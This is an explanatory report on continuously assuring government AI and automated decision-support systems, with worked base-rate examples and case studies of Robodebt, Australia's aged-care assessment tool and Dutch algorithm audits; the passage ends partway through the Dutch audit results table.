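# Continuous assurance for AI decision support in the public sector: evidence trails, contestability and auditability

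## What assurance means before and after a system goes live

Continuous assurance is the practice of gathering and judging evidence about a computer system for as long as an organisation uses it, with the power to change, pause or withdraw the system if the evidence reveals problems. In government, it matters most for decision support systems, which produce a score, classification or summary that informs a decision an official formally makes. Public bodies use these systems to help decide who gets a benefit or a care package, which premises to inspect and which tax returns to examine more closely. Some use machine learning and others are little more than a points table, but most of the same questions apply to both.

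A benefits office, for example, pays a few hundred thousand claims and has the staff to recheck only a small part of them. Its analysts build a model from past claims that turned out to be right or wrong. The model scores every current claim, and the highest-scoring claims go on a list. An official opens each file on the list, asks the claimant for payslips or bank statements, and decides whether the payment is correct.

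In this arrangement, the model's scores determine who has to produce six months of bank statements and, where the rules allow it, whose money stops while the office waits for them, although the model itself never cuts anyone's benefit. Yorke (2026) argues more generally in *Beyond accuracy* that AI that sorts or summarises information can redirect attention and resources without determining anybody's entitlement, and that putting a human in charge of the final decision does not settle what justified relying on the output. Britain still has few such models. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, and four more in development and testing.

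### Approval before launch

Assurance means using evidence to give others justified confidence that a system does what its owner claims. The word comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three parts: measuring how the system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a benchmark, and communicating the result to the people who have to rely on it. The benchmark matters because without standards, in the government's phrase, "we have advice, not assurance". Communication matters because a project team that has satisfied only itself has not yet assured anyone else. Yorke counts documentation, organisational procedures, review and audit as parts of assurance alongside technical tests.

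Much of this work happens before launch. Initial certification is any approval given once, before a system goes live, based on the evidence gathered by then. It may be an impact assessment, in which the office tries to anticipate the system's wider effects, such as those on equality and privacy. It may be a questionnaire about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects, with more scrutiny for riskier answers. Or it may be a conformity assessment, which tests a product against a list of requirements before it reaches the market.

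Before the benefit model goes live, a careful team would run it on old claims whose outcome the office already knows, measure how many wrong claims it catches and how many correct ones it flags, and compare the results for different groups of claimants. Only a check at this stage can stop a bad system before it affects anyone.

The difficulty is that assurance depends so heavily on the early check. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, argues that the assurance field consists almost entirely of pre-release checkpoints, with little infrastructure for observing systems in use, and that even a flawless evaluation captures a single moment. The paper also criticises evaluators for studying outputs and neglecting outcomes. In the benefit office, the output is a flag on a file, and the outcome might be that a family goes a month without money because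 of it. Such outcomes can't be measured before launch because they haven't happened yet.

### Why an approval goes stale

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the correct outputs, that can degrade performance. If more people take up irregular app-based work, the benefit model will process income patterns that were rare in the claims it was trained on. If the government makes a one-off payment to every household, a sudden rise in a bank balance will no longer be a sign of undeclared income.

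The model may also change without the office touching it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for business systems, describes a system that passes its tests today and fails them tomorrow because the provider has quietly updated the underlying model. This is mostly a problem for systems that run on someone else's language model. A small statistical model that the office trained and runs on its own machines doesn't change in this way. But offices buy much of their software, and suppliers add AI features to products already in use. At workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, participants said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check each new feature against policy before switching it on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on those workshops and reviews 87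 papers.

Policy can change the population a system assesses much faster. When the pandemic began, the Department for Work and Pensions relaxed some of its normal checks to pay people quickly. In Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, overpayments rose from 9.4% of spending in 2019-20 to 14.7% in 2021-22, then fell to 8.5% by 2025-26, according to the *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog. Nearly all of the change came from people who joined in the first year of the pandemic. Overpayments made up 25.8% of spending on that group in 2020-21, against 9.8% for existing claimants. The Office for Budget Responsibility thinks the relaxed checks probably explain most of the rise, with a surge in self-employed claimants adding to it, though it stresses that evidence on causes is thin. A model that passed every test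 in January 2020 would have been assessing a different population by the summer.

Officials may also change how they review files once a system is live. An official who has opened ten flagged files and found eight of them in order will probably read the eleventh faster, while one who found eight cases of fraud may open it already suspicious. A test on old claims cannot detect either habit because no officials take part in it. Rao and colleagues suspect that research has neglected this side of monitoring, because how people change their behaviour around a system came up more in the workshops than in the literature.

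### The same model with fewer wrong claims

A model's performance can change even when the model does not. Suppose the benefit model catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones, and that the office measured both rates properly before launch. How often a flag is right still depends on the share of claims that are wrong.

| Per 1,000 claims | If 10% are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
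| Wrong claims | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Correct claims flagged | 45 | 49 |
| All flags | 125 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |
| Claims classified correctly | 93.5% | 94.7% |

If p is the share of claims that are wrong, the share of flags that are right is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)).

When 10% of claims are wrong, the office makes fewer than two checks for every wrong claim it finds. When 2% are wrong, it makes four, and three of every four people who get the letter have done nothing wrong. Yet an office that tracked only overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row of the table, would record an improvement. Accuracy rises because the model does better on correct claims than on wrong ones, and there are now more correct claims.

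These error rates are realistic. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that in 2025-26 the department overpaid 33 in 100 claims for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, but only 2 in 100 for the State Pension. The imaginary model would be right in 89% of its flags on Pension Credit and 25% on the State Pension, so approval for one benefit is very little evidence of how the model would perform on another. Rates also change within a benefit. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the share of overpaid claims rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 in a single year, which would take the model's flags from being right about one time in seven to one time in three. The fivefold fall in the table is steeper than that change, and the share of overpaid Universal Credit claims has fallen only from 24 in 100 at the pandemic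 peak to 21. The example also makes the model look better by holding the 80% and the 5% fixed, when new kinds of claimant would probably change those too.

The office's staff see that 64% of flags used to be right and that 25% are right today. There may be fewer wrong claims than before, or 10% of claims may still be wrong and the model may have decayed until it catches only 15% of them. The decayed model would flag 60 claims per 1,000 and be right about 15. A healthy model with fewer wrong claims to find would flag 65 and be right about 16, so staff couldn't tell the two cases apart from the log. But the decayed model would miss 85 wrong claims in every 1,000 claims and need repair, while the healthy one may not be worth running.

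A control group, meaning a set of cases picked at random without the model and checked in the same way, shows whether errors have become rare or the model has decayed. Out of 500 random claims, the office would expect to find about 10 wrong ones if errors have become rare and about 50 if the model has decayed. National Audit Office figures show the same ambiguity in Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff go back over existing Universal Credit claims. In 2024-25, 20% of the claims reviewed were incorrect, fewer than the department expected. That figure alone could reflect either fewer errors or poorer targeting. The department is unusually well placed to tell which, because its staff check a random sample every year for the national statistics, with 13,000 cases in the latest round.

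Most offices have no baseline, meaning measurements taken when a system goes live for comparison with later ones. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established one. Rao and colleagues also report that correct answers tend to arrive late, be expensive to obtain or never arrive. This is certainly true of benefits, where the office learns whether a claim was right only if an official checks it, and officials mostly check the claims the model has flagged.

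### Evidence that keeps coming

Accountants faced this problem decades ago. A yearly audit works tolerably well on paper ledgers, but by the 1980s large companies had billing systems that handled enormous volumes without paper. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted in 2018) describes software that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors. It drew key figures from a running system, compared them with set standards and alerted the auditor to any deviations.

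*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) illustrates continuous auditing with a telephone billing system. Each day the software collected figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious data errors and the total billed in dollars. It then checked fixed relations between such figures. For example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, less those that failed a check, adjusted for the change in the amount held over. When the figures did not agree, an alarm went off at one of several levels, from a fault in the auditing software itself to a crisis for top management. Tests that auditors used to perform once a year could run daily, and the auditors could concentrate on the exceptions.

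In 2022 researchers applied the idea to AI, with software that audits an AI system automatically and in near real time against relevant norms and standards. The analogy is imperfect because books have to balance, which lets a program detect a billing fault without knowing anything about individual customers, while a benefit office has no equation for working out how many wrong claims it should be finding. Even for billing, Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds, and thirty years later Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps.

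Continuous assurance for public-sector decision support relies more on people and periodic checks than its name suggests, and does not require rerunning every test all the time. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed evaluation framework, separates four activities: periodic review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge, and reassessment after particular events. In the benefit office, that could mean a yearly review, a monthly count of flags and how many were right, a planned attempt by a separate team to find claims the model misclassifies, and a reassessment whenever ministers change the savings limit. Under the framework, the original approval also states what would invalidate it, which seems sensible and takes almost no effort. The rest of the framework is untested, and its suggested frequencies are illustrative. Re-certification, a fresh approval at a set interval or after a material change,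 is another way to limit how long the evidence is relied on, and British central government guidance covers its timing.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) usefully distinguishes monitoring, which observes how a system behaves, from assurance, which also covers reassessment, escalation and changes to whether the system may stay in use. If the monthly figures turn bad and nobody in the office has the authority to switch the model off, the office has monitoring but not assurance. This seems to be common. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

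Continuous assurance also has drawbacks. Random checks affect people who have done nothing to attract attention, detailed logs hold personal data, and checking the model takes staff away from checking claims. There is also no agreed, ready-made method, and Rao and colleagues heard repeated calls for guidance on the basics. A light yearly review might be enough for a model that sorts internal post. The case for doing more is strongest where a flag can lead to someone losing their income.

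### What a claimant needs and what an auditor needs

Assurance depends on an evidence trail, the full set of records that show how a system was built, changed, tested and used. The trail includes longitudinal evidence, which is repeated measurements of the same system over time, and a decision record for each case, from the inputs to the official's reasons.

Auditors and people affected by decisions both rely on the evidence trail. Auditability means that an outsider can check claims about a system by examining its records and testing it. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. The UK government lists contestability among its principles for AI, with the qualifier "where appropriate". A right of appeal does not help people who cannot find or afford it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit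 in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a literature review, describes existing routes to redress as out of reach for the citizens whom wrong decisions hit hardest.

A claimant whose payment the office has cut needs:

- notice of the decision, and of the system's part in it
- reasons specific enough to answer
- the data about them that the office used, so that they can spot a mistake
- a route of challenge that they can afford, with a deadline they can meet
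- a reviewer with the power to correct the decision, who does more than run the model again

An auditor needs:

- every version of the model and its rules, with the dates of use
- logs of scores and flags and of what officials did next, including each override, where an official departed from the system's recommendation
- test results from before launch and since, with the baseline
- access to the system, to run fresh tests, and to the people who operate it

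The lists have the decision record in common. If the office never stored which data and version produced a score in March, the claimant cannot dispute the score in September and the auditor cannot reproduce it. The same literature review concludes that an agency has to design systems to be auditable from the start.

In other respects, claimants and auditors have different needs. A claimant needs an answer about one case before the rent is due, while an auditor needs thousands of cases and can usually wait. Nobody can tell from a single file that three in four flags are wrong, and an auditor who proves it has still not established whether a particular claimant was paid correctly. Auditors, unlike claimants, are allowed to see other people's data and details of fraud detection that the office has good reason to keep private.

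Auditors and claimants also need different kinds of explanation. The literature review gives the example of a benefit refusal in which the leading factors were "age" and "employment history". An auditor can use this information about the model's statistical associations to look for discrimination. But it does not show that the associations are legitimate or the refusal proportionate, and it gives the claimant nothing to reply to. A claimant could use a payslip to answer a reason such as "Your declared income was £400 below what your employer reported in May".

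Access is also a problem for auditors. The score may sit on a supplier's server and the official's action in a separate case-management system, and Rao and colleagues found that scattered logs and poor visibility into suppliers' products were both obstacles. Internal auditors are better placed because they work inside the organisation but separately from the team that runs the system. *Building trust in AI*, from CIPFA, the British professional body for public finance, recommends that they look for ongoing evidence rather than rely only on a sign-off at launch, but says many do not yet have the skills to do this.

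The lists do not fully cover people who get a demand for documents although their claims are correct (45 to 49 per 1,000 in the worked example). If the official then leaves the payment unchanged, these people may have no formal decision to appeal against, and perhaps no letter that mentions a model. Only the auditor's logs would show that the same people are flagged repeatedly. Conversely, an appeals service can correct wrong decisions one at a time for years without anyone noticing that they share a cause, unless someone counts the successful appeals and passes the count to whoever monitors the model.

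## Australia: Robodebt and the aged-care assessment tool

Robodebt, as Australians called it, was a federal scheme that raised debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019. The scheme continued for more than two years while tribunal members cancelled debts one at a time because its method could not prove that anyone owed money. In November 2025 the federal government had another automated system determine how much home care funding an older person gets, and removed its assessors' power to override the result.

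Neither system uses machine learning. Robodebt relied on simple division, and the aged-care tool applies fixed rules to answers that an assessor enters. Most automated decisions in Australian government come from fairly simple rules-based systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

### A year's income divided by 26

People on Newstart, then Australia's main unemployment benefit, reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The more they earned, the less they received for that fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and usually covered a whole year. Comparing the two is a sensible way to find people who may have under-reported their earnings, and Centrelink had done it for years. An official would normally follow up a mismatch, if necessary by requiring payslips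 from the employer.

Robodebt removed most of that follow-up:

1. A computer compared a person's annual income in tax records with the earnings they had reported to Centrelink.
2. Where the tax figure was higher, Centrelink asked the person to confirm or correct it, from 2016 through a website.
3. If the person did not answer, or confirmed the annual figure without breaking it down, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights.
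4. The system reran the benefit's income test on the averages and treated anything paid above the result as a debt.
5. Centrelink demanded the money. It could add a 10% recovery fee, hand the debt to private collectors or take it out of the person's next tax refund.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings, and reports all of this truthfully. In this example, which uses round figures close to Newstart's in 2016, the full benefit is A$530 a fortnight. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$100 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

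| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1 to 13 (in work) | Fortnights 14 to 26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$530 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$530 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | A$5 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$525 |

The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the income test reduces the fortnightly payment by A$75 for the first band and A$450 for the second, leaving A$5. Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt comes to A$6,825, or A$7,507.50 with the recovery fee, although the person owes nothing.

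Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it gives wrong figures for casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who lose work halfway through a year. Many people on unemployment benefit are in one of these groups.

The debt calculation did more damage because Centrelink no longer had to prove the debt and recipients had to disprove it. That could mean finding six-year-old payslips from an employer that no longer existed. Some people never saw the letter because it went to an old address, and Centrelink counted their failure to reply against them. Because so little manual work remained, Centrelink could increase these checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

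The scheme was also unlawful. Under social security law, a debt exists only if the person received more than they were entitled to, and an annual average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services identified the problem before launch, warning in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead.

### Rulings that nobody put together

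Someone who disputed a Robodebt could ask Centrelink to review it and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could cancel the debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Other members ruled the same way, and lawyers in a later class action listed 76 such rulings in their court documents.

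After each ruling, Centrelink cancelled or recalculated that claimant's debt but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher tier, which published its decisions, and first-tier rulings on social security stayed private. A claimant could therefore win on a point of law that applied to every averaged debt in the country without other claimants ever hearing about it.

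The reasoning in Carney's ruling applied to every debt based on averaging alone, because averaging could not prove a debt without other evidence. One such ruling was reason enough to stop and get proper legal advice, and dozens of them were a very clear warning. To act on it, someone had to read the rulings, separate those about one person's facts from those about the method, and take the result to an official who could pause the scheme. Centrelink's appeals process worked adequately for the people who used it, but the agency learned nothing from the results.

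Counting the rulings alone might not have been enough. Some 433,000 people received unlawful debts, so the 76 rulings amount to about one for every 5,700 people. A manager who tracked only the share of debts that tribunals had struck down on this ground would have thought Robodebt was working very well. Most people do not appeal, particularly when they assume that the government's computer must be right, so a low rate of successful appeals is weak evidence that a system works.

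The royal commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the failure of the usual checks disheartening. It named the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about federal agencies), the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal work, in a passage that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This seems a little harsh on the tribunal, which had to decide individual cases and had no power to stop a programme. The Ombudsman did examine the whole scheme in 2017, but Robodebt ran for another two and a half years.

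### Refunds, settlements and two recommendations

Robodebt ended through a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, the government conceded that it had no proper basis for her debt. It had stopped raising debts on averaged income alone about a week earlier.

A class action followed, and the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement was in addition to the government refunding the money it had collected and dropping the remaining debts. After the royal commission uncovered more about what officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the matter. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million,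 subject to the court's approval. The two settlements total A$587 million, an average of about A$1,350 for each person with an unlawful debt. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands.

The commission reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations, two of which concern automation in general. The Attorney-General's Department reprints both. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It also says that wherever an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor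 and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and usability for the public.

A body like the one described in recommendation 17.2 could have collected the tribunal's rulings in 2017 and asked Centrelink how it planned to respond. But both recommendations use the words "should consider", so a government can follow them without doing much.

### How the aged-care tool sets a budget

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, meals and similar help so that older people can stay in their homes. Since the programme began on 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has classified applicants.

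An assessor goes through the tool's questions with the older person, covering everyday tasks, health, memory and living situation. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the assessor can enter the answers in an online portal or an app that works offline, or write them on paper and enter them later. Clinical staff do the comprehensive assessments and non-clinical staff do the simpler ones. The questions draw on 11 validated measures, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*.

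Two separate algorithms then process the answers. The classification algorithm assigns the person a funding level. There are eight ongoing levels, worth from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began, so a level or two can decide whether someone has help in the shower every morning or twice a week. The priority algorithm assigns a category from standard to urgent, which affects how long the person waits for the money. The Australian National Audit Office report *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. Given the same answers and the same version of the rules, it should produce the same result every time.

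Formally, a human still makes the decision. Officials explain in emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) that an "assessment delegate" approves a person's access to care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and sets the level under section 78. But the delegate must set the level using the criteria and methods in the government's rules. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's view that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's result. The IAT is therefore decision support in form only, since the official who makes the decision has no choice about the outcome.

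### Who can change the result

Assessors had heard that they would be able to exercise clinical judgement over the tool's results, but the government removed that ability without consultation or announcement when Support at Home began, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called this a betrayal of the group's intentions. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports testimony to a Senate hearing that the government made the decision in the run-up to the 2024-25 budget, about 18 months before launch. At the same hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it took no account of their written observations.

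An applicant can ask the department for an internal review and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024. A reviewer can correct an answer that the assessor got wrong, which may lead to a different level. But if every answer is accurate and the result is still absurd, section 78 requires the level that the rules produce, so review does very little to fix problems caused by the rules themselves.

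Requests for review have been unusually high. A Senate inquiry heard that there had been 834 since November, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (July 2026). In *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* (2026), the opposition MP David Batt puts the number at 989 in five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. Aged Care Guide (2026) lists outcomes for some of the requests: reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

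Reviewers thus changed 59% of the decisions that they either upheld or altered. People ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. The small number of requests is not reassuring either. The department completes about 200,000 assessments a year, and well under 1 in 100 people seem to have asked for a review, but Robodebt also had a low rate of successful appeals. The 215 withdrawals should be examined more closely, since a frail applicant may withdraw because the department fixed the problem or because they were too tired to go on.

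As of late November 2026, assessors still cannot override the tool. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to let them, sponsored by the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). It would allow a qualified assessor to overturn a result that underestimates a person's needs or priority (Aged Care Insite, 2026). The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government opposes it and has a large majority. At the end of November, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had called for immediate legislation on overrides.

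The government prefers a narrower route, which it expects to open in January 2027. A case could go to the System Governor, the office at the head of the aged-care system, which could change the outcome in exceptional circumstances. This would give a few people a remedy, but an assessor who sees a wrong result would have to persuade someone else to look at it while the older person waits.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the department's defence

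The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, after months of complaints. The office at first said it was examining the complaints, not the algorithm itself. Critics found this distinction close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners still welcomed the investigation, and asked for human oversight and accessible review in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). By June the government had quietly started its own rapid review, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026), which also described a man who was rated a low priority before he died.

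The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes's summary, it found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not told the public enough to understand how answers turn into results. The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with both of the royal commission's recommendations on automation. This is slightly unfair in the case of the recommended monitoring body, because no single department could set one up for the whole government, but the department could have published its own rules on the first day.

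It published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts would be able to reproduce a result from it. That should be easy for a system of fixed rules. An auditor with the complete rules, the version used and the person's answers could recalculate any classification by hand, which would be impossible with a large neural network. Publishing the complete rules would also help applicants. Suppose an assessor has recorded that a woman can shower with some help, when she can't shower at all. Without the rules, she can't tell whether that answer lowered her classification.

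The department also makes a serious argument that a standard method shares limited funding consistently and equitably. If results depended on which assessor visited, two people with the same needs could end up at different levels, and a generous assessor's clients might push others down the queue. A government spokesperson quoted by Aged Care Insite said that a broad discretion would risk "undermining fairness and, importantly, slowing access". Access is slow, with about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, according to the ANAO. But those people were waiting for an assessor to visit, and an override happens after the visit, so it is not obvious how much longer overrides would make them wait.

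The fairness argument is stronger, particularly against the Senate's bill, which lets assessors move people up but not down. The department could test this argument if assessors had to record their reasons for each override. It could then compare override rates between assessors and have a sample rechecked to see whether they were correcting the tool's mistakes or being lenient. Abolishing the override removed this source of evidence. Even without the power to change the result, assessors could record the level they would have chosen, so that the department could track where their judgement differs from the tool's rules.

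As evidence of testing, the department cites about 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm. Critics reply that the algorithm was never trialled before launch, which emerged at a Senate hearing, according to Aged Care Guide. Both accounts could be accurate, because trials of the questions show whether assessors can use them and answer them consistently, but not whether the final rules put people at the right level when no one can correct them. The Ombudsman observed that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

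Critics have other evidence, of mixed quality. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients get more funding, but the examples may still be sound. According to iTnews, many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level than before. This is harder to dismiss, though the new programme's levels do not match the old ones exactly.

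The technical objection in Aged Care Insite's report on the investigation is that errors compound when a tool combines 11 separately validated measures. If each measure were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because a small error in one answer often leaves the level unchanged. But it shows why combining good measures doesn't guarantee a good tool. The critics who raise this objection also say that nobody has studied how well the combined result predicts what happens to people.

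The IAT's error rate is still unknown. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or estimate how many people had received an incorrect one. The department could measure this by having experienced clinicians set levels for a few hundred randomly chosen assessments, without seeing the tool's results, and comparing the two. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers make a similar comparison, it will be the first measurement of the tool's accuracy, more than a year after it took over setting levels.

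### Fixed rules also need watching

A fixed rule needs repeated testing even though it doesn't learn and nobody retrains it, because it can drift from the law when the law changes. The Targeted Compliance Framework, another Centrelink system, can stop a jobseeker's payments for missing required activities. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut someone off, but nobody updated the software to include the new step. The largely automated system went on stopping payments wrongly for more than two years, as iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) advised all agencies to keep automated decisions in line with the law through "ongoing testing and assurance".

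Robodebt went wrong in a different way. Its rule was defective from the start, so monitoring would mainly have given officials a second chance to notice the defect. In one respect, monitoring is easier with fixed rules. A defective rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone in the same position, so one well-investigated complaint can expose thousands of other cases, whereas a wrong result from a statistical model may just be one of the errors that its designers expected. But this only helps if officials are prepared to believe the complaint. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short report built around one man's case, made that argument a month after the jobseeker findings.

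### Reform since the royal commission

Australian law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 2001. Parliament added similar powers to other laws piecemeal, and the Attorney-General's Department has found 46 instances of legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include safeguards, while others contain little beyond the authorisation. In November 2024 the department opened a consultation on replacing these provisions with a single framework. It promised only that work on the framework would inform the government's thinking about a monitoring body, and the existing powers stayed in force. The consultation closed in early 2025 and had not led to a law by September 2026.

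People also have trouble finding out that a computer was involved in a decision. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automated decisions, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on how they used automation, according to iTnews.

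In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. This is firmer than a consultation, but it only commits the government to writing rules, which no agency has to follow yet. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) stated in September that there was still no government commitment to safeguards. That overlooks the July announcement, although the announcement would have made no noticeable difference to an older person with a doubtful classification.

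By contrast, another government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. These decisions call for discretion or judgement, and they are the ones where a fixed rule is most likely to miss something. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, says the bill needs much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

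Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, which she says would carry out both of the royal commission's recommendations. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate, require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, and objects mainly to fixing one system at a time after a scandal. She also cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but it covered only her electorate and is a weak guide to national opinion. The national council for older Australians and the federation of disability organisations have both called for safeguards of this kind. But private members'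 bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support, and the government has its own framework to write.

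## The Netherlands: audited algorithms and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Over six years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal became public in 2019 and brought down the government in 2021. From 2013 to 2020, the office used a self-learning risk model to choose which benefit applications staff would check by hand, and the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality (Amnesty International, 2021). The data protection authority found this discriminatory. Strict rules and harsh debt recovery also did a great deal of harm, but the model's role in the scandal pushed Dutch public bodies to start auditing algorithms.

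### How the Court of Audit examines an algorithm

Auditors had little guidance on how to tell whether a government was using an algorithm responsibly, so the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit framework in *Understanding Algorithms* (2021). Another reason for the framework, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, was a ruling that a fraud detection instrument breached European law.

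The framework is a long list of questions, each paired with the risk it addresses. There are 8 on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy, and a further set on IT controls such as access rights and backups. Ethics is a fifth heading with no questions of its own, because the Court attached its ethical principles to the other four. Many of the questions concern what happens after launch:

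- Does the organisation weigh the risks again at fixed moments?
- Does it update the model when the law changes? (A model built on last year's rules may contain last year's thresholds.)
- Does it monitor the output, given that a model sometimes stops working in practice?
- Does it keep logs that show when someone changed the algorithm?

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) first used the framework for a full audit in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). It asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk and to support the explanation with documents. At least two auditors judged the answers before the whole team discussed them. The organisation could then respond and send more documents, and the auditors judged again. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, the remaining risk was high by default, but the auditors could lower it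 if the context or another safeguard justified doing so. One high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

The auditors saw the models but mostly assessed the controls around them. An organisation could pass without the Court measuring how often its algorithm was wrong. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, although the approach is reasonable for one team examining nine very different systems.

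### Three passes and six failures

| Algorithm | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Passed |
| Matching traffic fines to number plates | Fine collection agency | Passed |
| Alerts to municipalities about welfare payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Passed |
| Covid support for businesses | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
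| Housing benefit | Tax office's benefits department | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| State pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Forecasting where crime will occur | Police | Failed on several counts, including no bias check and no privacy assessment |
| Searching for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Justice ministry's migration department | Failed on several counts, including outsourcing without clear responsibilities |
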